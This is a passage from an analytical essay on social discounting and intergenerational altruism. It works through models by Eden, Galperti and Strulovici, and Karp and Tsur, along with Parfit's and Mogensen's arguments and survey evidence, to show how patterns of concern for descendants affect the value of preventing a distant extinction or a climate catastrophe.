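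Such a planner still has to find out how altruistic the present generation is, and saving behavior may understate it. Nesje (2022) points out in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* that if people also care about other families' descendants, anyone who saves for their own children also benefits strangers who care about those children, but has no reason to count that benefit when deciding how much to save. If this wider concern adds 10% or 20% to the altruism that saving reveals, the utility discount rate of 1.5% that William Nordhaus inferred from markets falls to 1.2% or 0.9%.

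### Counting later generations directly

A planner may value later generations whether or not their ancestors care about them. Farhi and Werning (2006), in *Inequality, Social Discounting and Progressive Estate Taxation*, consider a planner who counts the parent's welfare, which already includes some concern for the child, and also gives the child's welfare its own weight. This adds to the weight the parent already places on the child's consumption, so the planner is always more patient than the parent.

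In their model, even a slight difference in patience has large effects. The published version, *Inequality and Social Discounting* (2007), compares two planners who must insure people against luck that only those people can observe. If the planner counts only the first generation's welfare, the efficient policy makes rewards and penalties permanent, so descendants inherit their ancestors' luck in full. Inequality then grows without limit, and consumption shrinks toward zero for nearly everyone. If the planner also counts later generations directly, the effect of ancestors' luck fades and inequality stays bounded.

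Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, asks what happens if the planner also counts earlier generations. Suppose parents give their child's consumption a weight of 0.5, and the planner gives each generation's welfare 0.9 times the weight of the one before. With only parents and children, the child's consumption counts 0.9 directly and 0.5 through the parents, or 1.4 in total, while the parents' consumption counts 1. The planner would take a unit from the parents to give the child as little as 0.72.

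If the grandparents are included at the same factor of 0.9, their welfare has a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11. They give the parents' consumption a weight of 0.5, so it now counts 1 + 0.5 × 1.11 = 1.56 in total. The child's consumption still counts 1.4, and the ratio of the child's weight to the parents' is 1.4/1.56 = 0.9. The parents' altruism toward the child no longer raises this ratio above 0.9, because the grandparents' equal altruism toward the parents offsets it.

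The same cancellation works for longer chains of concern. Let s be the planner's factor, 0.9 in the example, and let f(k) be the weight that people give to consumption k generations later. If the line of ancestors has no beginning, the total weight on generation t's consumption is

sᵗ × [1 + f(1)/s + f(2)/s² + f(3)/s³ + …]

The bracket is the same for every generation, so it does not affect comparisons between them, and the planner discounts consumption utility at s. This holds whether people are paternalists or pure altruists, since either attitude can be written as a set of weights f(k).

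Eden's result requires the bracket to be finite. For exponential discounters, this means δ must be below s, so the planner must be more patient than the people. If the planner is less patient, the preferences of very distant ancestors outweigh everything else. The calculation then makes sense only if there was a first generation, and far from that generation the discount factor approaches δ regardless of the planner's own factor.

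The result also requires either constant population growth or parents whose concern for each child does not depend on how many children they have. If parents care less about each child when they have more children, falling birth rates mean that each later child receives more concern, and the planner should discount the future slightly less.

To estimate the effect of ignoring altruism, Eden used historical and projected population figures and a weight of 0.067 on a child's lifetime consumption. For a planner who does not discount later generations' welfare, ignoring altruism changed the annual discount rate by at most 0.01 percentage points over the next thousand years. For a planner who discounts it by 10% a year, the change was at most 0.15 points.

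### Whose preferences count, and how often

Eden's result depends mostly on counting past generations. If the planner ignores them, altruism lowers the discount rate over the next 25 years by about 0.25 percentage points a year in the calibration without social discounting. That figure depends on the very low weight of 0.067, and with a weight of 0.5 and a constant population it would be about 1.6 points. The effect fades over longer horizons because a generation far in the future has many ancestors after the starting date whose concern still counts.

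Eden offers two reasons to count the dead. First, if a planner's job is to satisfy preferences, people's preferences about what happens after their death count like any others. The second reason applies if the job is to make lives go well as people experience them. A planner in the grandparents' time could have pleased them with a promise about their descendants' consumption. A later planner who keeps the promise acts as if the grandparents' wishes still counted, though the dead have nothing left to gain. This argument supports a practice of honoring such wishes, but gives little reason to start honoring them if nobody made the promise.

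A more basic objection is that altruistic satisfaction should not count at all. Eden cites Ronald Dworkin, Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher for the charge of double counting: if a child's consumption matters because it is good for the child, a planner who adds the parent's satisfaction counts the same good twice. Debraj Ray replies that people's concern for their descendants is a feeling as well as a moral judgment. People take pleasure in their descendants' happiness and suffer when their descendants do, and he sees no reason for a planner to treat these feelings differently from other forms of utility.

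Eden thinks the dispute may not matter much, since the planner's discount rate is nearly the same either way. That is true if past generations count, but if they don't, the child's weight in the example is either 0.9 or 1.4, depending on how the dispute is resolved. Ray's reply also makes it harder to justify counting past generations, because it relies on pleasure and suffering, which end at death.

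### A consistent planner for inconsistent generations

Galperti and Strulovici describe another planner, who adds up the welfare of only the present and future generations. Suppose people discount with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, which corresponds to altruism weights of 0.4, 0.16 and so on. Suppose also that the planner gives successive generations' welfare weights of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The child's consumption then counts 0.4 through the parent's welfare and 0.4 through the child's own, a total of 0.8. The grandchild's consumption counts 0.32 through the parent's welfare, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through the child's and 0.16 through the grandchild's own, a total of 0.64.

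The planner therefore discounts consumption exponentially, although every generation is present-biased. In general, if the planner weights generation t's welfare by αᵗ, with α = δ(1 − β), the weight on generation t's consumption is δᵗ, and no other welfare weights give this result. Economists working with quasi-hyperbolic discounting had often dropped β when judging policies, with some hesitation, and Galperti and Strulovici give a justification for doing so.

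The same method makes the planner inconsistent over time when people discount exponentially. If people have a discount factor of 0.8 and the planner weights successive generations' welfare by 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, the weights on consumption begin 1, 1.6, 1.92. Today the planner values a unit of consumption for generation 2 at 1.2 units for generation 1. Once generation 1 is the present generation, that value rises to 1.6 units.

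Galperti and Strulovici take this as a sign that a consistent planner is hard to construct outside the quasi-hyperbolic case. But when each generation discounts exponentially, a planner who favors the present generation's welfare can be consistent. For example, welfare weights of 1, 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on give consumption weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on.

The planner who drops β is much less patient about welfare than Eden's result requires. This planner gives the next generation's welfare a weight of only 0.4, so people's own δ of 0.8 alone determines the planner's rate. If that weight were 0.9, the discount factor for distant consumption would approach 0.9 instead, even with earlier generations left out.

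## What the result implies for preventing a distant catastrophe

Sáez-Martí and Weibull's recursion can be used to calculate how much a generation loses if its line ends early, although their 2002 working papers do not discuss catastrophes. Later authors have studied catastrophes and kinship using discount functions of a similar shape.

### What a distant extinction costs the present

Suppose humanity dies out just before generation 10, roughly 300 years from now, and every generation that lives has a consumption utility of 1. Generation 0 then loses f(10) + f(11) + f(12) and so on. It would give up at most this much consumption utility to prevent the extinction for certain.

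| Pattern of altruism | Total weight on the future | Loss, extinction from generation 10 | Loss, extinction from generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, α = 0.4 | 2 | 0.268 | 0.029 |
| Indirect, 0.4 on children | 0.67 | 0.00017 | 0.00000002 |
| Indirect, ⅔ on children | 2 | 0.052 | 0.0009 |
| Direct, α = ½ | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The first two rows describe parents who care equally about their children's welfare. The first would give up more than a quarter of her consumption utility to prevent the extinction, and the second less than a five-thousandth. The second parent is also less altruistic overall, so the third row uses altruism weights that add up to ⅔, as in the first row. The direct altruist still loses five times as much as the parent in the third row, and 32 times as much if extinction comes at generation 20. So knowing how much people care about their children, or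 even about the future as a whole, is not enough to tell how much they would give up to prevent a distant extinction.

Direct concern for the generations that never live accounts for only 0.0005 of the direct altruist's loss of 0.268. The rest comes through generations 1 to 9, who are worse off because they too care about what comes after them. Anyone who thinks a planner should ignore such altruistic satisfaction will therefore disregard nearly all of the loss.

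With α = ½, the kinship case, the loss is infinite whatever the date of the catastrophe, so generation 0 would accept any finite sacrifice to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction a million years from now. This is hard to accept as advice. A planner who also counts past generations, as Eden proposes, can ignore the pattern of altruism and use her own discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the loss is 3.5.

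### Adding a risk of extinction

Humanity might die out for other reasons before generation 10. If each generation has a known probability s of being followed by another, generation t exists with probability sᵗ, and its expected discount weight is sᵗf(t). Multiplying both sides of the recursion by sᵗ shows that the corresponding altruism weights are sᵗf\*(t). The factor sᵗ does not change the sign of any weight, so a known constant risk cannot turn altruism into spite or spite into altruism.

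Mogensen notes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that Nicholas Stern puts the risk of human extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, the probability s that humanity survives a 30-year generation is about 0.97. The direct altruist's loss from the catastrophe at generation 10 then falls from 0.268 to 0.178, because some of the lost generations might never have lived anyway. In the kinship case, the loss becomes finite, at about 12.5 times generation 0's own consumption utility.

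The discount rate matters less when the date of a catastrophe is unknown. Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, compares two ways of losing 100 units of utility a year forever. If the loss is certain to begin in 200 years, people who discount utility at 1% a year would give up 13.5 units a year to avoid it, and people who discount at 3% would give up 0.25, a 55-fold difference. If the loss instead has a constant chance of beginning each year, with an average wait of 200 years, they would give up 33.3 and 14.3 units. The difference shrinks because the loss might begin soon, and even impatient people care about the near future.

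The pattern of altruism also matters less when each generation faces a 3% risk of extinction. If a policy removed that risk entirely, the direct altruist with α = 0.4 would gain 0.264, and the indirect altruist with the same total altruism would gain 0.168. The ratio is 1.6, compared with 5 for preventing an extinction that is otherwise certain at generation 10.

A risk of unknown size does not fit the model. Suppose it is equally likely that every generation is certain to have a successor or that each has only an 80% chance of having one. Generation 0 then estimates a 90% chance that its children will exist. If they do, their existence is evidence for the safe possibility, so they estimate a 91% chance that their own children will exist. The two generations therefore discount the next generation differently, even though each cares equally about its children, and the model requires all generations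 to share one discount function.

Applying the test for altruism anyway gives a wrong answer. Suppose each generation cares only about the next one's welfare, with a weight of 0.8, and generation 0's expected discount weights are 0.72 for its children and 0.525 for its grandchildren. The test gives 0.525 − 0.72² = 0.006, which implies a small direct concern for the grandchildren that generation 0 does not have. Because the error is upward, the test could also miss slight spite toward them.

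### People who never exist

The example assumes that a generation counts as 1 if it lives and 0 if it never does. The theory of discounting doesn't support either number. If we add 5 to every generation's consumption utility, the ranking of consumption plans stays the same as long as the same generations exist under each plan, because every plan gains the same amount. But the loss from extinction at generation 10 rises sixfold, from 0.268 to 1.61. If we subtract 2 instead, each generation that lives counts as −1, and extinction becomes a gain.

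Two parents can make identical choices about saving and still disagree about whether extinction is a disaster. To settle this, they would have to judge how much a person must consume for that life to be worth adding, and discount weights and altruism weights don't determine that level.

The problem disappears if the catastrophe leaves people alive but poorer, because adding a constant to their utility then doesn't change the difference in utility with and without the disaster.

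### When each generation can leave prevention to the next

Direct altruists may all want a catastrophe prevented but disagree about who should pay, as with the sea wall. Suppose the cost of prevention grows by half with each generation of delay. With α = 0.4, a generation can either pay 1 itself or leave its children to pay 1.5, which it counts as only 0.6. It therefore prefers to leave the job to its children, who in turn prefer to leave it to theirs.

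Karp and Tsur (2008), in *Time perspective and climate change policy*, analyze a game of this kind, in a paper published in 2011. Each generation's policymaker either pays to stabilize greenhouse gases or carries on as usual. Carrying on raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that permanently cuts income by a fixed share. Stabilizing does not remove the risk but keeps it from rising. In their calibration, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 15% without stabilization and 1% with it. (They give the second figure as 0.5%, but the hazard rate they use implies 1%.)

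Their utility discount rate starts at 3% a year, drops to 1% after 30 years and eventually reaches zero. They derive this pattern from time perspective, the tendency for a year to look shorter the further away it is, rather than from altruism. Karp supports the idea with a drawing of a railroad track, in which the gaps between the ties shrink toward the horizon, but by a smaller proportion each time.

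That rising ratio also guarantees non-negative altruism weights. The discount function in the climate game meets this condition, so pure altruists could play the game with the same preferences. Altruism and time perception still explain those preferences differently. A distant year looks short because of how people perceive time, which gives no obvious reason to care less about the people who will live in it.

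The game can have more than one outcome. A generation that pays to hold the risk down gains less if its successors will let it rise, so a generation's best choice can be whichever policy, stabilizing or carrying on, it expects later generations to follow. Karp and Tsur compare these outcomes with what the first generation would choose if it could impose one of the two policies forever. The table converts their results into shares of world income for a catastrophe that cuts income by 20%.

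| Income growth per year | First generation would impose stabilization if it costs up to | Stabilization is a possible outcome up to | Carrying on is a possible outcome from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

With 1% growth, if stabilizing costs 3% of income, the first generation would want it imposed, but the generations may carry on without stabilizing because each expects the next to do the same. At a cost of 3.5%, they may instead stabilize even though the first generation would prefer that nobody did. The range of costs that allows too little prevention is much wider than the range that allows too much. With 2% growth and a cost between 1.1% and 1.2%, carrying on is the only outcome, even though the first generation would impose stabilization.

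These amounts depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In the table, the elasticity of marginal utility, a standard measure of this, is 2. Karp and Tsur report cases with elasticities from 1.1 to 4, in which the highest cost the first generation would accept ranges from 15% of world income to 0.2%.

### Whether catastrophic risk makes discounting unimportant

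Some economists think discounting hardly matters when the stakes are catastrophic. Martin Weitzman showed that if there is a large enough chance that future consumption will fall to almost nothing, the first unit of consumption safely transferred to the future can have infinite value. William Nordhaus, though critical of Weitzman's broader conclusions, called discounting a "second-order issue" in such cases.

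Karp doubts this. An infinite value for the first unit transferred makes some transfer worthwhile, but it does not determine how much. In his example, there is a 5% chance that people a century from now will have nothing to consume except what people today set aside for them. If people today discount utility at 0.1% a year, they should set aside 21% of their consumption, and if they discount it at 1%, they should set aside 13%. At discount rates above 0.74%, a given percentage change in the rate affects the transfer more than the same percentage change in the probability of disaster. At 0.1%, the change in probability has about six times as much effect as the change in the rate.

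The people in Karp's example survive the disaster and consume what people today have saved for them. After an extinction, savings are useless, and the value of prevention depends directly on the discount weights of the lost generations. In the extinction example, two parents who cared equally about their children differed by a factor of about 1,500, which suggests that Karp's doubt applies at least as strongly to extinction.

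### Whether kinship can justify caring less

The recursion shows which attitudes a set of discount weights implies, but not whether those attitudes are defensible. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts that people may give special weight to their children's welfare, and somewhat less to their grandchildren's, but he denies that this justifies an ordinary discount rate.

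Parfit's main objection is that kinship cannot excuse grave harms. Suppose the US government plans atmospheric nuclear tests and expects the fallout to kill several people. The government may usually put its own citizens first, but Parfit thinks it should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean on the grounds that foreigners' deaths count for less. He suggests the same holds for grave harms to remote descendants.

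Mogensen has two replies. First, relationships do seem to matter when people cause harm. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers toward one, but not if the one were their own child. Second, large policies change who is born. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the policy we rejected, so on some views our choice has not made them worse off and therefore has not harmed them.

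The trolley case shows only that kinship can strengthen the reasons against harming someone. To justify continuing to enjoy something that will kill people in 300 years, a generation would need to show that distance weakens the ordinary reasons against harming a stranger. The second reply is stronger, though it depends on a disputed account of harm. Extinction is a special case because most of the loss in the example comes from people who never live, and an objection to harming people does not clearly cover them.

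Parfit also argues that a kinship discount should level off. Perhaps effects on our children should concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but he doubts that the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth. Whether the discount levels off can depend on whether it applies to welfare or to consumption. In the kinship case, the discount weights on consumption level off at once, even though the altruism weights on welfare never do.

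Mogensen agrees that the discount must level off, since we should never value a descendant less than a stranger alive today. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would break this rule unless we valued one of our own more than 1,710 living strangers. A rate that falls over time makes the generations' plans inconsistent with one another, but he does not find this troubling, because people with different loyalties have no duty to agree.

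Kinship also gives a person no reason to discount the welfare of other people's descendants. Mogensen answers that climate policy is a decision for everyone now alive, and that all future people will be descendants of that group. He keeps the limit on discounting even though no living person is a stranger to the group, because the limit should not depend on whether we happen to discover people on another planet.

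Mogensen concludes that, leaving extinction risk aside, the discount weight should probably never fall below 1/500. The weight falls below that at generation 7 for the indirect altruist who puts 0.4 on her children, and at generation 25 for the direct altruist with α = 0.4. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 generations, a weight of 1/500 on each makes the loss from extinction 20 times the present generation's consumption utility. Mogensen accepts that kinship discounting may still require very great sacrifices.

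### What surveys say about concern for later generations

In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked Americans how many future generations "we" should have in mind in collective decisions, counting a generation as 25 years. Their five preregistered studies had 3,876 participants, recruited online. Most participants' answers averaged about 9 generations, while those of the roughly one-fifth who said they cared equally about people 1,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead averaged about 19. Answers varied widely within both groups.

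Other questions asked about concern for particular generations, and the answers depended heavily on the scale:

- When participants rated their obligation to each block of five generations from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning as much as to the present, the average fell to half only after about 30 generations.
- When they divided 100 points of moral concern among the present and the next 100 generations, they gave more than half to the present.
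- When they rated concern for each of 50 generations from 0 to 3, the average among the less impartial majority dropped below 1 at the eighth. The researchers describe this as near zero, but the figure was 0.92, almost a third of the maximum.

It is unclear whether these answers measure discount weights or altruism weights, because the questions did not separate a generation's consumption from its welfare. Suppose someone gives 55 points to the present and 45 to the future. If the points are discount weights, the total weight on future consumption is 45/55, or 0.82. If they are altruism weights, A is 0.82 and the total weight on future consumption is 4.5.

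The obligation ratings cannot be altruism weights on the same scale, because thirty generations at half weight or more add up to at least 15, and the limit is 1. The ratings could be discount weights, but then they would conflict with the 100-point answers, which give the whole future less weight than the present.

A survey could measure discount weights by asking people to trade consumption between generations. It could measure direct concern for grandchildren by asking how much people would pay for a policy that benefits the grandchildren without changing the children's welfare. None of these studies asked either question, and the researchers warn that people may express more concern than they would act on if acting required a sacrifice.

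Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, tested whether concern for future generations is more closely related to distance in time or social distance. Among 5,801 students in 12 countries, temporal and social discounting both helped predict how much a student discounted future generations, but social discounting, the tendency to care less about socially distant people, was the better predictor. This fits an explanation based on altruism somewhat better than one based only on how people perceive time.
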